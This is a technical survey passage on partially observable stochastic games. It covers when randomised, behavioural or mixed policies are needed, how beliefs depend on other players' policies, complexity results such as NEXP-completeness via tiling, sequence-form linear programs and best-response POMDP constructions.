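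Simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information, even in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where there is no secret to know before the players move. They are equivalent to moves in turn where the later player cannot see the earlier move, as in the unrolling of a POSG into a tree. Chatterjee and colleagues use the same device whenever at least one player has a partial view. With simultaneous moves counted this way, the only two-player games in the classification where randomising never helps are those with nothing hidden. Schmid describes a related result of his own, which links the number of actions an optimal policy has to mix to how uncertain the player is about the opponent's state.

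#### Tossing all the coins in advance

A POMDP without a time limit has infinitely many deterministic policies, so the simple argument from a finite list doesn't work. Chatterjee and colleagues instead use what they call a derandomisation technique.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and follows a behavioural policy. Before play, it draws an infinite sequence of random numbers $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1. At step $n$, it takes action 0 if $x_n$ is at most the probability that its policy assigns to action 0 at the current history, and action 1 otherwise.

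Fixing the sequence $x$ removes all randomness from the agent's behaviour and gives a deterministic policy $\sigma_x$ that uses only what the agent has observed. The random policy's probability of success is the average of the success probabilities of the policies $\sigma_x$ over all sequences $x$. At least one $\sigma_x$ must therefore do at least as well as the random policy, and the agent can follow it instead. Most of the technical work in the proof is showing that this average over infinitely many sequences is well defined.

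The last step fails when there is an opponent. Against any one opponent policy, some sequence still does at least as well as the average. But a different opponent policy may require a different sequence, and an opponent who knows which sequence the player has chosen can respond to it.

#### A partially informed player who wins by guessing

*Randomness for Free* gives an example of a turn-based game in which only player 1 has an incomplete view. Player 1 wants to reach a goal state, but player 2 can first steer the game into either of two states that look the same to player 1. Action $a_1$ leads to the goal from one of these states, and $a_2$ leads to it from the other. The wrong action eventually brings the game back for another attempt.

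If player 1 could see the state, it would win at once. If it can't and follows a deterministic policy, even a complicated one that changes with every attempt, player 2 can work out its next action and steer into the state where that action is wrong. Player 2 can do this every time and so keep player 1 from ever reaching the goal.

If player 1 tosses a fair coin at each attempt, it chooses correctly with probability 1/2, whatever player 2 does. The probability of not having reached the goal after ten attempts is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, and it shrinks towards zero as play continues. The coin thus raises player 1's guaranteed probability of winning from 0 to 1. Here the player with less information has to randomise, whereas in the hiding game of the previous section it was the hider, who knew where the object was.

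Chatterjee and colleagues show that one can remove a game's built-in chance events, such as dice rolls, in exactly those classes of two-player games where randomising helps, because the players can produce the randomness themselves. To choose one of $n$ outcomes, each player secretly picks a number from 0 to $n-1$, and the remainder after dividing the sum by $n$ determines the outcome. If either player picks uniformly at random, all outcomes are equally likely, whatever the other player does. This would fail if everything were visible and the players took turns, because the second player could see the first number and choose the outcome.

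### An equilibrium always exists in a finite game

Hespanha and Prandini show that random policies are enough, even when deterministic ones are not, in two-player POSGs with a finite horizon and finitely many states, actions and observations. Each player minimises its own cost, and the two costs need not be opposites, so the result covers general-sum games.

The proof writes the whole game as one table. Each player has finitely many deterministic policies, so the table can have a row for each of player 1's policies and a column for each of player 2's, with the expected costs in the cells. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in mixed policies.

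The last step converts these mixed policies into behavioural ones, using conditional probabilities as in Kuhn's theorem. Hespanha and Prandini prove that this conversion leaves both players' expected costs unchanged, and that every behavioural policy can be obtained this way from some mixed one. So if a player could gain by switching to another behavioural policy, it could also gain by switching to a mixed one, which contradicts the equilibrium in the table.

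For this to work, a behavioural policy must be able to depend on the player's own past actions as well as on its observations. A deterministic policy doesn't need the past actions as input because the player can always reconstruct them, but a player who randomises has to remember which actions it took.

The proof also gives a method for finding an equilibrium, but the method quickly becomes useless as the number of decisions grows. With two actions and two observations, a player who makes four decisions can have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 different observation sequences, and so $2^{30}$ deterministic policies, more than a billion. Hespanha and Prandini therefore also derive a step-by-step condition that is necessary and sufficient for a pair of policies to be an equilibrium, but they give no efficient way to find such a pair.

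### Players with the same reward

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves that a common-payoff game has at least one optimal *joint policy* (one policy for each player) that is deterministic, so the players do not need to randomise even when they have different information.

One test problem is a two-agent version of the tiger problem, with a tiger behind one door and a treasure behind the other. When both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and neither knows what the other has heard or done. A deterministic joint policy tells each agent what to do after every sequence of sounds. There are finitely many of these policies, and however the agents randomise, their expected reward is a weighted average of the policies' values. The best deterministic joint policy is therefore at least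 as good as any random one, just as in a POMDP. Hidden information creates a need to randomise when somebody gains from predicting the player, but not on its own.

The result assumes that someone chooses all the agents' policies together. Suppose two robots can each enter the left or right room, and they earn 1 if they enter different rooms and 0 otherwise. Sending the first robot left and the second right is optimal, and so is the reverse. But if the robots follow different plans, they end up in the same room. If both must run the same program and cannot tell which robot they are, any deterministic program also sends them to the same room. If each instead goes left independently with probability $p$, they enter different rooms with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/2 at $p=1/2$. The expected reward is not linear in $p$ because both robots must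 use the same probability.

Choosing one player's policy at a time can also lead to a poor result. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set of policies can be a Nash equilibrium even though two teammates would both gain by switching together. If two robots earn 2 for meeting upstairs, 1 for meeting downstairs and 0 for missing each other, both going downstairs is an equilibrium.

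### An agent without memory

The proof for POMDPs assumed that the agent remembers its history. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation may gain by randomising, even without an opponent. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states, like two rooms that look the same. One action takes the agent to the left room and the other to the right. The agent earns 1 whenever it changes rooms and loses 1 whenever it stays.

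An agent that sees the room changes every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, so that each step counts for 10% less than the one before, it earns a total of 10. Other agents do worse:

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always choose the same action (deterministic, no memory) | −8 at best |
| Toss a fair coin at every step (random, no memory) | 0 |
| Alternate between the two actions (deterministic, with memory) | 8 at worst |

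A deterministic agent without memory can change rooms at most once. If it starts in the right place, it earns 1 and then loses 1 at every later step, for a total of 1 − 9. An agent that alternates must remember its last action. Even if it loses 1 at the first step, it earns 1 at every later step, for a total of −1 + 9.

The corner argument fails in this example because the agent uses the same probability $p$ of choosing "left" at every step. From the second step on, it changes rooms with probability $2p(1-p)$, so its expected reward per step is $4p(1-p) - 1$, which is −1 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and 0 at $p = 1/2$. An agent with a full memory never has the same history twice in one run, so it can set the probability for each decision separately, and its expected reward is linear in each probability.

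The agent must also toss a new coin for each decision. If it tosses a single coin before it starts and then always chooses the same action, it averages two bad deterministic policies and earns at most −8. The behavioural policy is therefore better here than any mixed policy, which cannot happen when an agent has perfect recall.

Randomising is a poor substitute for memory, as the gap between 0 and 8 shows. It also helps only where the agent's observations are ambiguous. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that an agent without memory can act deterministically without loss on every observation that only one state can produce.

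### Teams that need a shared coin

When a team faces an opponent, its members may need to randomise together. Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players 1 and 2 form a team against player 3. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 announces a bit, truthfully or not, and both other players hear it. Players 2 and 3 then guess the hidden bit, neither knowing the other's guess. The team earns 1 if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise. Player 1 therefore has to inform player 2 without informing player 3.

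If the team uses deterministic policies, player 3 can work out what player 2 will guess, because both hear the same announcement. By making the same guess, player 3 ensures that the team never wins, and the team's guaranteed payoff is −1.

Suppose each teammate randomises independently. After a given announcement, let $r$ be the probability that the hidden bit is 1, and $g$ the probability that player 2 guesses 1. The team wins with probability $rg$ if player 3 guesses 0, and with probability $(1-r)(1-g)$ if player 3 guesses 1. The product of these probabilities is $r(1-r)\,g(1-g)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. The team can reach 1/4 if player 1 announces a random bit and player 2 guesses at random, which gives an expected payoff of −1/2.

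Before the game, the teammates toss a coin and keep the result secret from player 3. If it lands heads, player 1 tells the truth and player 2 believes the announcement. If it lands tails, player 1 lies and player 2 guesses the opposite of what it hears. Player 2 is always right, but player 3 learns nothing from the announcement and is wrong half the time. The team's expected payoff is 0. The team cannot do better, because player 3 can always guess at random.

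One can treat the team as a single player who makes both teammates' decisions. This player knows the hidden bit when it makes the announcement but no longer knows it when it makes player 2's guess. It therefore lacks perfect recall, even though neither teammate forgets anything, and Kuhn's theorem does not apply. Under a behavioural policy, the teammates randomise independently. Only a mixed policy, in which they draw a joint plan at random before play, can link the lie to the teammate's disbelief.

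A team without an opponent does not need to randomise. Its expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities of its joint plans, so some deterministic joint plan is optimal. With an opponent, the reward the team can guarantee is the minimum of several such functions, one for each of the opponent's replies. Maximising that minimum may require a mixture of joint plans that the teammates cannot produce by randomising separately.

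The problem also disappears if nobody has private information. According to *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017), a team with perfect information does just as well without a shared source of randomness or a way to communicate during play. A team with imperfect information can do worse if it lacks either. Communication during play is always at least as useful as shared randomness, since the team can use it to coordinate in any way that shared randomness would allow.

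The table lists the type of policy that is enough for each kind of problem. Unless otherwise noted, every player remembers its own history.

| Problem | Type of policy that is enough |
|---|---|
| POMDP | Deterministic |
| POMDP, agent reacts only to its latest observation | Behavioural, if the agent has to remain without memory |
| Two-player zero-sum game, players take turns and see everything | Deterministic; in games without a time limit, this may only come arbitrarily close to the best guarantee |
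| Two-player zero-sum game with hidden information or simultaneous moves | Behavioural |
| Two-player general-sum POSG with a finite horizon | Behavioural, for an equilibrium to exist |
| Common-payoff game with a finite horizon | Deterministic, if someone chooses all the players' policies together |
| Zero-sum game between two teams with private information | Mixed, with each team drawing a joint plan before play |

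## Theorems on what a player must know, remember and compute

POMDP methods do not work in general even in common-payoff games, where deterministic policies are enough, so the need to randomise is not the only difference between games and POMDPs. A player's belief depends on policies that nobody has chosen yet, so a solver cannot compute the belief first and then choose actions. Some games also require much more memory than a POMDP, and the best joint policy for two partners can be far harder to compute than the best policy for one agent.

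### Beliefs that contain the other players' policies

In a POMDP, the agent gets its new belief from the model, its previous belief, and its latest action and observation. In a game, the belief also depends on the other players' policies, as the seeker's did in the hiding game. Suppose player $i$ has the history $h^i$ and wants to know how likely it is that the state is $s$ and that the only other player, $j$, has the history $h^j$. Bayes' rule gives

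$$\Pr(s,h^j \mid h^i) \;\propto\; E(s,h^i,h^j)\,\prod_{k}\pi^j(a^j_k \mid h^j_k)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. The factor $E$ depends only on the rules of the game and is the probability that the world produces the state $s$ and all the recorded observations if both players take the recorded actions. The product is the probability that player $j$ takes those actions under its policy $\pi^j$, where $h^j_k$ is its history at its $k$-th decision. Player $i$'s own policy would multiply every term by the same number, so it drops out in the rescaling. With more players, the formula has one such product for each player other than $i$. Summing over all $h^j$ gives the belief about the state alone.

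Suppose two workers share a reward, and a valve is faulty with probability 0.1. Only the first worker can see the valve, and the second can only hear whether the first rings a bell. After hearing the bell, the second worker's belief that the valve is faulty is

$$\frac{0.1\,r_{\text{faulty}}}{0.1\,r_{\text{faulty}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{fine}}}$$

where $r_{\text{faulty}}$ and $r_{\text{fine}}$ are the probabilities that the first worker rings in each case. The belief is 1 if the first worker rings only for a fault, 0.1 if the first worker always rings, and 0 if the bell means that all is well. The second worker can't interpret the bell without knowing the first worker's policy, and the first worker can't choose a sensible policy without knowing how the second will react.

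Becker and Sunberg deal with this by storing a separate state distribution for each joint history. Once a player knows the other players' policies, it can weight these distributions by how likely each joint history is under those policies. Until then, it knows only that the probability of a state lies between the lowest and highest values in the stored distributions. In the bell example these are 0 and 1, so the player knows nothing about the state's probability.

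Even a correct belief about the state is not enough to choose an action. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of two rescuers looking for a victim who is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and then enters a door. They earn 10 if both enter the right door, lose 10 if both enter the wrong one, and pay a penalty if they split up. A rescuer whose signal points left believes with probability 0.8 that the victim is on the left, whatever the partner's policy is. With a penalty of 20, the expected rewards are:

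| Partner's policy | Enter the left door | Enter the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter left | 6 | −20 |
| Always enter right | −20 | −6 |
| Follow its own signal | −0.4 | −13.6 |

If the partner always enters the right-hand door, the rescuer should do the same, even though the victim is probably on the left. The rescuer therefore has to predict what the partner will do, which depends on the partner's policy and on a signal the rescuer has not seen. Garrido-Merchán checks all sixteen pairs of deterministic policies and finds that the rescuers do best by ignoring their signals and agreeing on a door in advance, which earns 0 on average. If the penalty is only 2, they should both follow their signals, which earns 5.36. A planner who saw both signals would earn 6 in either case.

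The circularity disappears if one player's policy is fixed and known. *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (Chang, Erera and White, 2014) models a liquid-egg factory whose manager faces an attacker trying to contaminate the product. It assumes that the attacker knows the manager's policy but not everything the manager has observed. The attacker can then find a best response by solving a POMDP, in which it maintains a belief about the manager's recent information. But each manager policy leads to a different POMDP, so a search for a good policy has to solve the attacker's problem for each candidate.

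### Why one cannot simply work backwards

When all players see everything, a solver can work from the last decision back to the first, as in chess with a move limit. This *backward induction* works because the value of a position does not depend on how the players reached it. POMDP solvers apply it to beliefs instead of positions.

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio et al., 2023) shows with a small common-payoff game why this fails when information is hidden. The first player picks heads or tails. The second player then does the same without seeing the first player's choice. Both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

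Let $p$ be the probability that the first player picks heads. The second player then earns $p$ on average by picking heads and $1-p$ by picking tails, so the value of its decision is

$$\max(p,\,1-p)$$

This is 0.9 if $p$ is 0.9, but 0.5 if the first player tosses the coin. So the value of the last decision depends on the policy at an earlier decision, which backward induction has not yet reached. Sokota and colleagues call this the *backward dependence problem*.

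The players can earn the maximum of 1 here without randomising, by both always picking heads or both always picking tails. But the solver has no way to choose the second player's side before it has chosen the first player's.

Guessing $p$ does not solve the problem. Suppose that matching on heads earns 2 and matching on tails still earns 1. A solver that guesses $p = 0.2$ calculates that the second player earns 0.4 with heads and 0.8 with tails, so it chooses tails. It then works back to the first player, whose best reply is also tails, and the pair earns 1 instead of 2. Any guess below 1/3 has this result, while a guess above 1/3 leads both players to choose heads.

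In a common-payoff game, the players can avoid the problem by announcing their policies as they go. The second player then knows $p$, but not which side the first player picked. Reductions to a single planner's problem use this idea, with public belief states in place of ordinary beliefs. In a zero-sum game, announcing a policy gives information to an opponent, so this approach can produce policies that are easy to exploit.

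### When the set of possible states is not enough

A player who doesn't know the opponent's policy can't compute a probability for each state, but can still work out which states are possible. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games: How to Win when Belief Fails* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) calls the set of possible states the player's "belief", so the "belief" in its subtitle is a set of states without probabilities.

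Chatterjee and Doyen study two-player games without a time limit, in which player 1 tries to reach a target state whatever player 2 does. Player 1's objective is either to reach the target with probability 1 or to reach it with any probability above zero. A policy can meet the first objective even if it takes a million steps on average, and the second even if it succeeds only one time in a million, so neither objective is the same as maximising expected reward. Chatterjee and Doyen chose these objectives because no algorithm can decide in general whether a player can reach a target with probability at least 1/2, even with only one player.

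In their counterexample, player 2 first puts the game into one of two states, $q_1$ or $q_2$. Player 1 sees nothing until it reaches the target. Suppose, for example, that action $a$ reaches the target from $q_1$ with probability 1/2, action $b$ does the same from $q_2$, and otherwise the state does not change. After any number of failures, both states are still possible. A deterministic policy that depends only on the set of possible states therefore repeats the same action forever. If that action is $a$, player 2 chooses $q_2$ and player 1 never reaches the target.

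Player 1 can win by alternating between $a$ and $b$. Every second attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the probability of failing twenty times in a row is $1/2^{10}$. But alternating requires player 1 to remember the last action, which is not part of the set. In the guessing game in *Randomness for Free*, by contrast, player 2 could choose again before every attempt, and no deterministic policy worked.

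A probability distribution would have been enough in this example. If player 1 starts with probability 1/2 on each state and $a$ fails, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of $q_1$ to 1/3, so $b$ is the better choice. If $b$ also fails, the probabilities return to 1/2 each. But the game specifies no starting probabilities, because player 2 chooses the state.

In Chatterjee and Doyen's solution, the player also remembers a second set, the possible states from which it still has to try to reach the target. In the example, both states are in this set at first. Playing $a$ removes $q_1$ and playing $b$ removes $q_2$. Once the set is empty, the player fills it again. Each state is either impossible, possible and in the second set, or possible and not in it, so a game with $n$ states needs at most $3^n$ combinations. They prove that this works whenever player 2 sees everything and player 1 uses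 a deterministic policy.

In other games, player 1 needs far more memory. The table shows how many different memory contents player 1 may need to reach the target with probability 1.

| Player 1's policy | Only player 2 sees everything | Only player 1 sees everything | Neither sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, and player 1 sees which actions it takes | Exponential; the set of possible states is enough | No memory | Exponential; the set of possible states is enough |
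| Random, but player 1 does not see which actions it takes | Exponential; the set is not enough | No memory | At least a tower of exponentials |
| Deterministic | Exponential; the set is not enough | A tower of exponentials | At least a tower of exponentials |

A tower of exponentials is a number like $2^{2^{2^2}}$, which is 65,536. Adding one more level gives a number with 19,729 digits, and here the height of the tower grows with the size of the game. If any probability above zero will do, a player who randomises needs no memory, because they can choose every action with equal probability. The entries for deterministic policies stay the same.

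Surprisingly, in the middle column, a deterministic player 1 who sees everything needs memory the size of a tower of exponentials against an opponent who sees less. Chatterjee and Doyen explain that the extra information lets player 1 win from more states, but with policies that are much harder to carry out. If player 1 can randomise, it needs no memory in this case. The second row contradicts earlier work, which claimed that the set of possible states was enough.

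A player in a POSG remembers its own actions, so the first row applies to any player that can randomise. The larger numbers matter for devices that cannot randomise or cannot record what they did. These numbers are not evidence that a player needs more than a probability distribution to maximise expected reward against a known policy.

### How much computation the best policy takes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Four classes are important here, each of which contains the one before:

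- P: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ steps for an input of length $n$.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- EXP: exponential time, such as $2^n$ steps, is enough.
- NEXP: exponential time is enough to check a proposed solution, though finding one may take longer.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class.

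In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) study the problem of deciding whether some joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least $K$ within a given number of steps, which must be smaller than the number of states. They prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more players who share a reward. With one player, it is the finite-horizon POMDP problem, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown to be PSPACE-complete.

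The problem belongs to NEXP because a joint policy lists an action for every history, and a computer can write down this list and calculate its expected reward in exponential time. To show that the problem is as hard as any in NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues translate a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle consists of a square grid, some types of tile, and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. One type must go in the top left corner. The question is whether the whole grid can be tiled under these rules.

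For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the game goes as follows:

1. The world draws two cells at random, one binary digit at a time, over 40 steps. Each player sees the position of one cell.
2. Each player names a tile type for its own cell, without knowing the other's cell.
3. The players get 0 if their answers are compatible and −1 if they are not. If the cells are the same, the tiles must match. If they are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules. If the first cell is the corner, its tile must be the prescribed one.

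If a valid tiling exists, both players can memorise it and always get a reward of 0. Conversely, an expected reward of 0 means the players never give incompatible answers. Since neither knows the other's cell, each must have a fixed answer for each of the 1,048,576 cells. Their answers must agree and obey all the rules, so they form a valid tiling. The model stays small because its states record only how the two cells are related, such as whether they are neighbours, and not where they are.

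The proof would fail if the players could see both cells. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) points out that players who knew their cells were the same could always give the same prearranged tile, even if no valid tiling existed. A single agent only has to find a good answer to each pair of cells, whereas two separated players need one set of answers that works for all pairs.

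The difficulty remains even if the players' observations together always reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding a third player who sees the state but cannot affect anything. The game is as hard as before because this player cannot tell the others what it sees. Garrido-Merchán reports that the result also holds with two players. If all the players could share all their observations without penalty, they would face an ordinary POMDP.

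#### What follows for conversions into a POMDP

Complexity theorists have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every common-payoff game. There is no such proof for POMDPs, because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different.

The known exact algorithms for finite-horizon POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues expect solving common-payoff games to take doubly exponential time, such as $2^{2^n}$ steps. Listing every history takes exponential time, while listing every policy takes doubly exponential time. If the player with two actions and two observations makes ten decisions instead of four, the number of observation sequences rises from 30 to 2,046, and the number of deterministic policies rises from $2^{30}$ to $2^{2046}$, which has 616 digits.

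If a computer could always convert a common-payoff game into a POMDP in polynomial time, every problem in NEXP would be solvable with polynomial memory, so PSPACE, EXP and NEXP would be the same class. Theorists think this very unlikely but have not disproved it. This result does not rule out exact conversions that produce an exponentially larger POMDP.

#### Teams that compete

In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider two teams of equal size, each with at least two members. They ask whether the first team has deterministic policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever deterministic policies the second team uses. This problem is complete for NEXP with an *NP oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly answers any question of the form "is there a solution that a computer could check in polynomial time?"

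A computer with such a device can guess the first team's policies and write out the game that remains for the second team, which is exponentially larger because its states contain whole histories. It then queries the oracle to check whether the second team has a reply that defeats those policies. Goldsmith and Mundhenk use two tiling puzzles to prove hardness. The first team must tile a grid so that the second team cannot continue the tiling from the grid's last row.

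Competition makes the problem harder only if the oracle makes NEXP more powerful, as most theorists assume. The proof needs two members in each team, since a single player would see every cell in question and could cheat. Goldsmith and Mundhenk therefore leave open the cases of one player against one and one against many. Allen asks instead whether the first team can get a positive reward whenever the second team also gets one, and proves that this question is complete for the same class with teams of any size.

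The restriction to deterministic policies is serious because competing players often have to randomise. A team that fails Goldsmith and Mundhenk's test may still be able to guarantee a positive reward with a randomised policy.

### Solving a zero-sum game with one linear program

In a two-player zero-sum game, allowing random policies makes the problem much easier. Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that computes the policy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, provided the player has perfect recall. The *sequence form*, which von Stengel (1999) describes in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, reduces this to a single *linear program*, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints.

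The obvious variables don't work well. In Kuhn poker, the probability that player 1 checks with the queen and then calls a bet is a product of two probabilities in its behavioural policy, so the expected payoff is not linear in them. It is linear in the probabilities of a mixed policy, but there are 64 of those. The sequence form has one variable for each sequence of the player's own actions. With the queen, these variables satisfy

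$$x_{\text{bet}} + x_{\text{check}} = 1, \qquad x_{\text{check, call}} + x_{\text{check, fold}} = x_{\text{check}}$$

For the mixed policy used earlier to illustrate Kuhn's theorem, $x_{\text{check}}$ is 1/2 and $x_{\text{check, call}}$ is 1/3. Dividing the second by the first gives the behavioural probability of calling, 2/3.

Let the vector $x$ contain these variables for player 1, and $y$ those for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$. Each ending of the game contributes one entry to the matrix $A$, equal to player 1's payoff at that ending multiplied by the probability of the chance events leading to it. In Kuhn poker, each player has 13 sequences, including the empty one, and $A$ has 30 nonzero entries, while a table of all pairs of deterministic policies would have 4,096 entries.

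Write the linear equations for $x$ as $Ex=e$ and those for $y$ as $Fy=f$. Player 1 wants the $x$ that gives the highest payoff against the worst possible $y$. For a fixed $x$, finding the worst $y$ is a linear program, and the duality theorem of linear programming turns this minimisation into a maximisation with the same value. Player 1's whole problem then becomes

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; f^{\top}v \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^{\top}v \le A^{\top}x,\quad Ex=e,\quad x\ge 0$$

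Each of player 2's information sets has an entry in $v$, and there is one more entry for the start of the game. An information set's entry measures what player 1 can still secure from there, weighted by how likely player 1's policy and chance are to lead there. These values depend on $x$, just as the second player's value in the coin game depends on $p$. The program can handle this dependence because it solves for $x$ and $v$ together instead of working backward from the last decision.

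This method does not work for two partners, because duality helps only if one player minimises. Partners want the $x$ and $y$ that together maximise $x^{\top}Ay$, which is not linear because both sets of variables are free and multiply each other.

The tree can be exponentially larger than its POSG, so solving a zero-sum POSG this way can take exponential time. That still puts the problem in EXP if there are fewer steps than states. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) cites the same algorithms to show that EXP contains a class of disputes in which two opponents each exchange private messages with a referee. So unless EXP and NEXP are equal, the hardest problems for two partners are harder than the hardest for two opponents.

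The program assumes perfect recall and a zero-sum game, and both assumptions matter. Koller and Megiddo show that deciding what a player without perfect recall can guarantee is NP-hard, and that the best behavioural policy may involve irrational probabilities. A team whose members have private information lacks perfect recall if it is treated as a single player. If the game is not zero-sum, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them.

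### Games without a time limit

When the number of steps is unlimited, some questions are *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Bernstein and colleagues cite a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several definitions of the best policy. The result also applies to games, because a POMDP is a game with one player, so it does not distinguish games from POMDPs.

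It also doesn't apply to every question about endless play. According to Chatterjee and Doyen, an algorithm can decide whether a player who sees its own actions can reach a target with probability 1, even if neither player sees everything. Discounting also helps because, as Becker and Sunberg note, one can stop planning once the remaining rewards are too small to matter. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 149 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total.

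### Hard cases and typical ones

All these hardness results are about worst cases. They show that some common-payoff games encode very large tiling puzzles, but not that two robots exploring a building face a similar problem. Roboticists routinely use POMDPs even though solving them is PSPACE-complete.

Some restrictions make games much easier to solve. Garrido-Merchán lists one case that is only NP-complete, in which each player fully sees its own part of the world, the players cannot affect each other's parts, and only the reward connects them. Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove that the cooperative problem is also NP-complete if every player reacts only to its latest observation, whether there is one player or several. POMDPs and common-payoff games therefore have the same complexity when players have no memory.

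Finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard in general, according to a proof by Rabinovich that Chang and colleagues cite.

The size of the games that have been solved varies widely. Hansen and colleagues defined a player's belief over both the state and everything the other players might still do, so the others' policies need not be known in advance. Their program discards plans that are not needed for any such belief. They tested it on a game in which two senders share a radio channel, with five states, and two actions and two observations per sender. A program that kept every plan ran out of memory after three steps, while theirs completed four with about 1% of the plans the other would have needed. Linear programs, by contrast, have solved simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions.

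## Algorithms that solve a game for one player at a time

A linear program for a zero-sum game finds a player's policy and the opponent's best replies together. But roboticists have good software for POMDPs and want to use it to solve for one player at a time. This works perfectly if the player knows the others' policies. If the player doesn't know them, a program can predict them from a model of how the opponents think, or it can compute best responses repeatedly and combine the results.

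### Turning a best response into a POMDP

Take player $i$ and a single opponent $j$ whose policy $\pi^j$ is fixed and known. Player $i$'s POMDP has these parts:

1. A state is a pair $(s,h^j)$, the state of the game and the opponent's history. The history has to be included because the opponent's next action depends on it.
2. The actions and observations are player $i$'s own.
3. When player $i$ takes action $a^i$, the opponent draws an action $a^j$ from its policy, the game moves to $s'$, and the opponent observes $o^j$. The new state is $(s',\,h^ja^jo^j)$, which has probability
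$$\pi^j(a^j \mid h^j)\;\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\;\mathcal{Z}^j(o^j \mid s,a,s')$$
4. The reward is player $i$'s average reward over the opponent's possible actions, $\sum_{a^j}\pi^j(a^j \mid h^j)\,r^i(s,a)$.

The POMDP uses player $i$'s observation probabilities from the game. If these depend on the previous state as well as the new one, the POMDP's state must include both.

Player $i$ can now compute its belief about the pair $(s,h^j)$ with Bayes' rule, because it knows $\pi^j$. An optimal policy for this POMDP is an exact best response to $\pi^j$. The construction works for any rewards, and with more opponents the state contains each opponent's history.

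The drawback is the number of states. An opponent with two actions and two observations has $4^{10}$ possible histories after ten steps, which is more than a million. The state can be smaller if the opponent uses less memory. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) studies games in which all players see the state and each other's actions. In these games, if the opponents remember only the last $K$ rounds, some deterministic policy that also remembers only $K$ rounds is a best response. The problem is much harder if an opponent secretly draws one of several such policies before a match, because the player must infer from the opponent's behaviour which one it is facing. Zhu and Lin show that this problem is a POMDP without a time limit, and that the best response may not be computable.

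Oliehoek and colleagues applied the best-response construction to their eight-card poker game, which otherwise has the same rules as Kuhn poker. The gambler acts first and the dealer second. Each player has 16 information sets, two for each card. Each information set produces exactly one belief, so the belief MDP is finite and standard dynamic programming solves it exactly.

They first used a game-solving program called Gala to compute an equilibrium, in which the dealer wins an average of 0.0625 coins per game. They then built a POMDP for the gambler in which the dealer follows the equilibrium policy, and another with the roles reversed. The policies that solved these POMDPs earned the same as the equilibrium policies, −0.0625 for the gambler and +0.0625 for the dealer. They also matched the equilibrium policies wherever those bet with probability 0 or 1. Elsewhere, betting and not betting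 were equally good, and the POMDP policies chose each with probability 0.5.

The result confirms that the solver found best responses. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest estimating the opponent's policy from repeated play when it is unknown, which works only as long as the opponent doesn't change its policy.

### Modelling the opponent's reasoning

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) introduces the *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), in which a state consists of a physical state and models of the other agents. The agent keeps a belief about both and updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation.

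A model of the other agent can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. It can also describe a rational agent with its own beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, so the models can be nested, with one agent having beliefs about what another believes about it, and so on.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi want an agent to act as well as it can given what it believes about the agents it actually faces. They do not aim for an equilibrium because a game can have several with no clear way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium policy does not specify how to act if the other agents do not follow theirs. For example, a driver pulling out into traffic has to predict what the other drivers will do, whether or not their behaviour is an equilibrium.

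In a two-agent tiger problem, an agent who listens may also hear a creak if the other agent opens a door. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random. An ordinary POMDP can treat the other agent as noise, for example by assuming that it opens a door with probability 0.2 each turn. An agent who is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left is then only $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 78\%$ sure one turn later. If the other agent never opens a door, the first agent will not learn this, because its model fixes the probability at 0.2.

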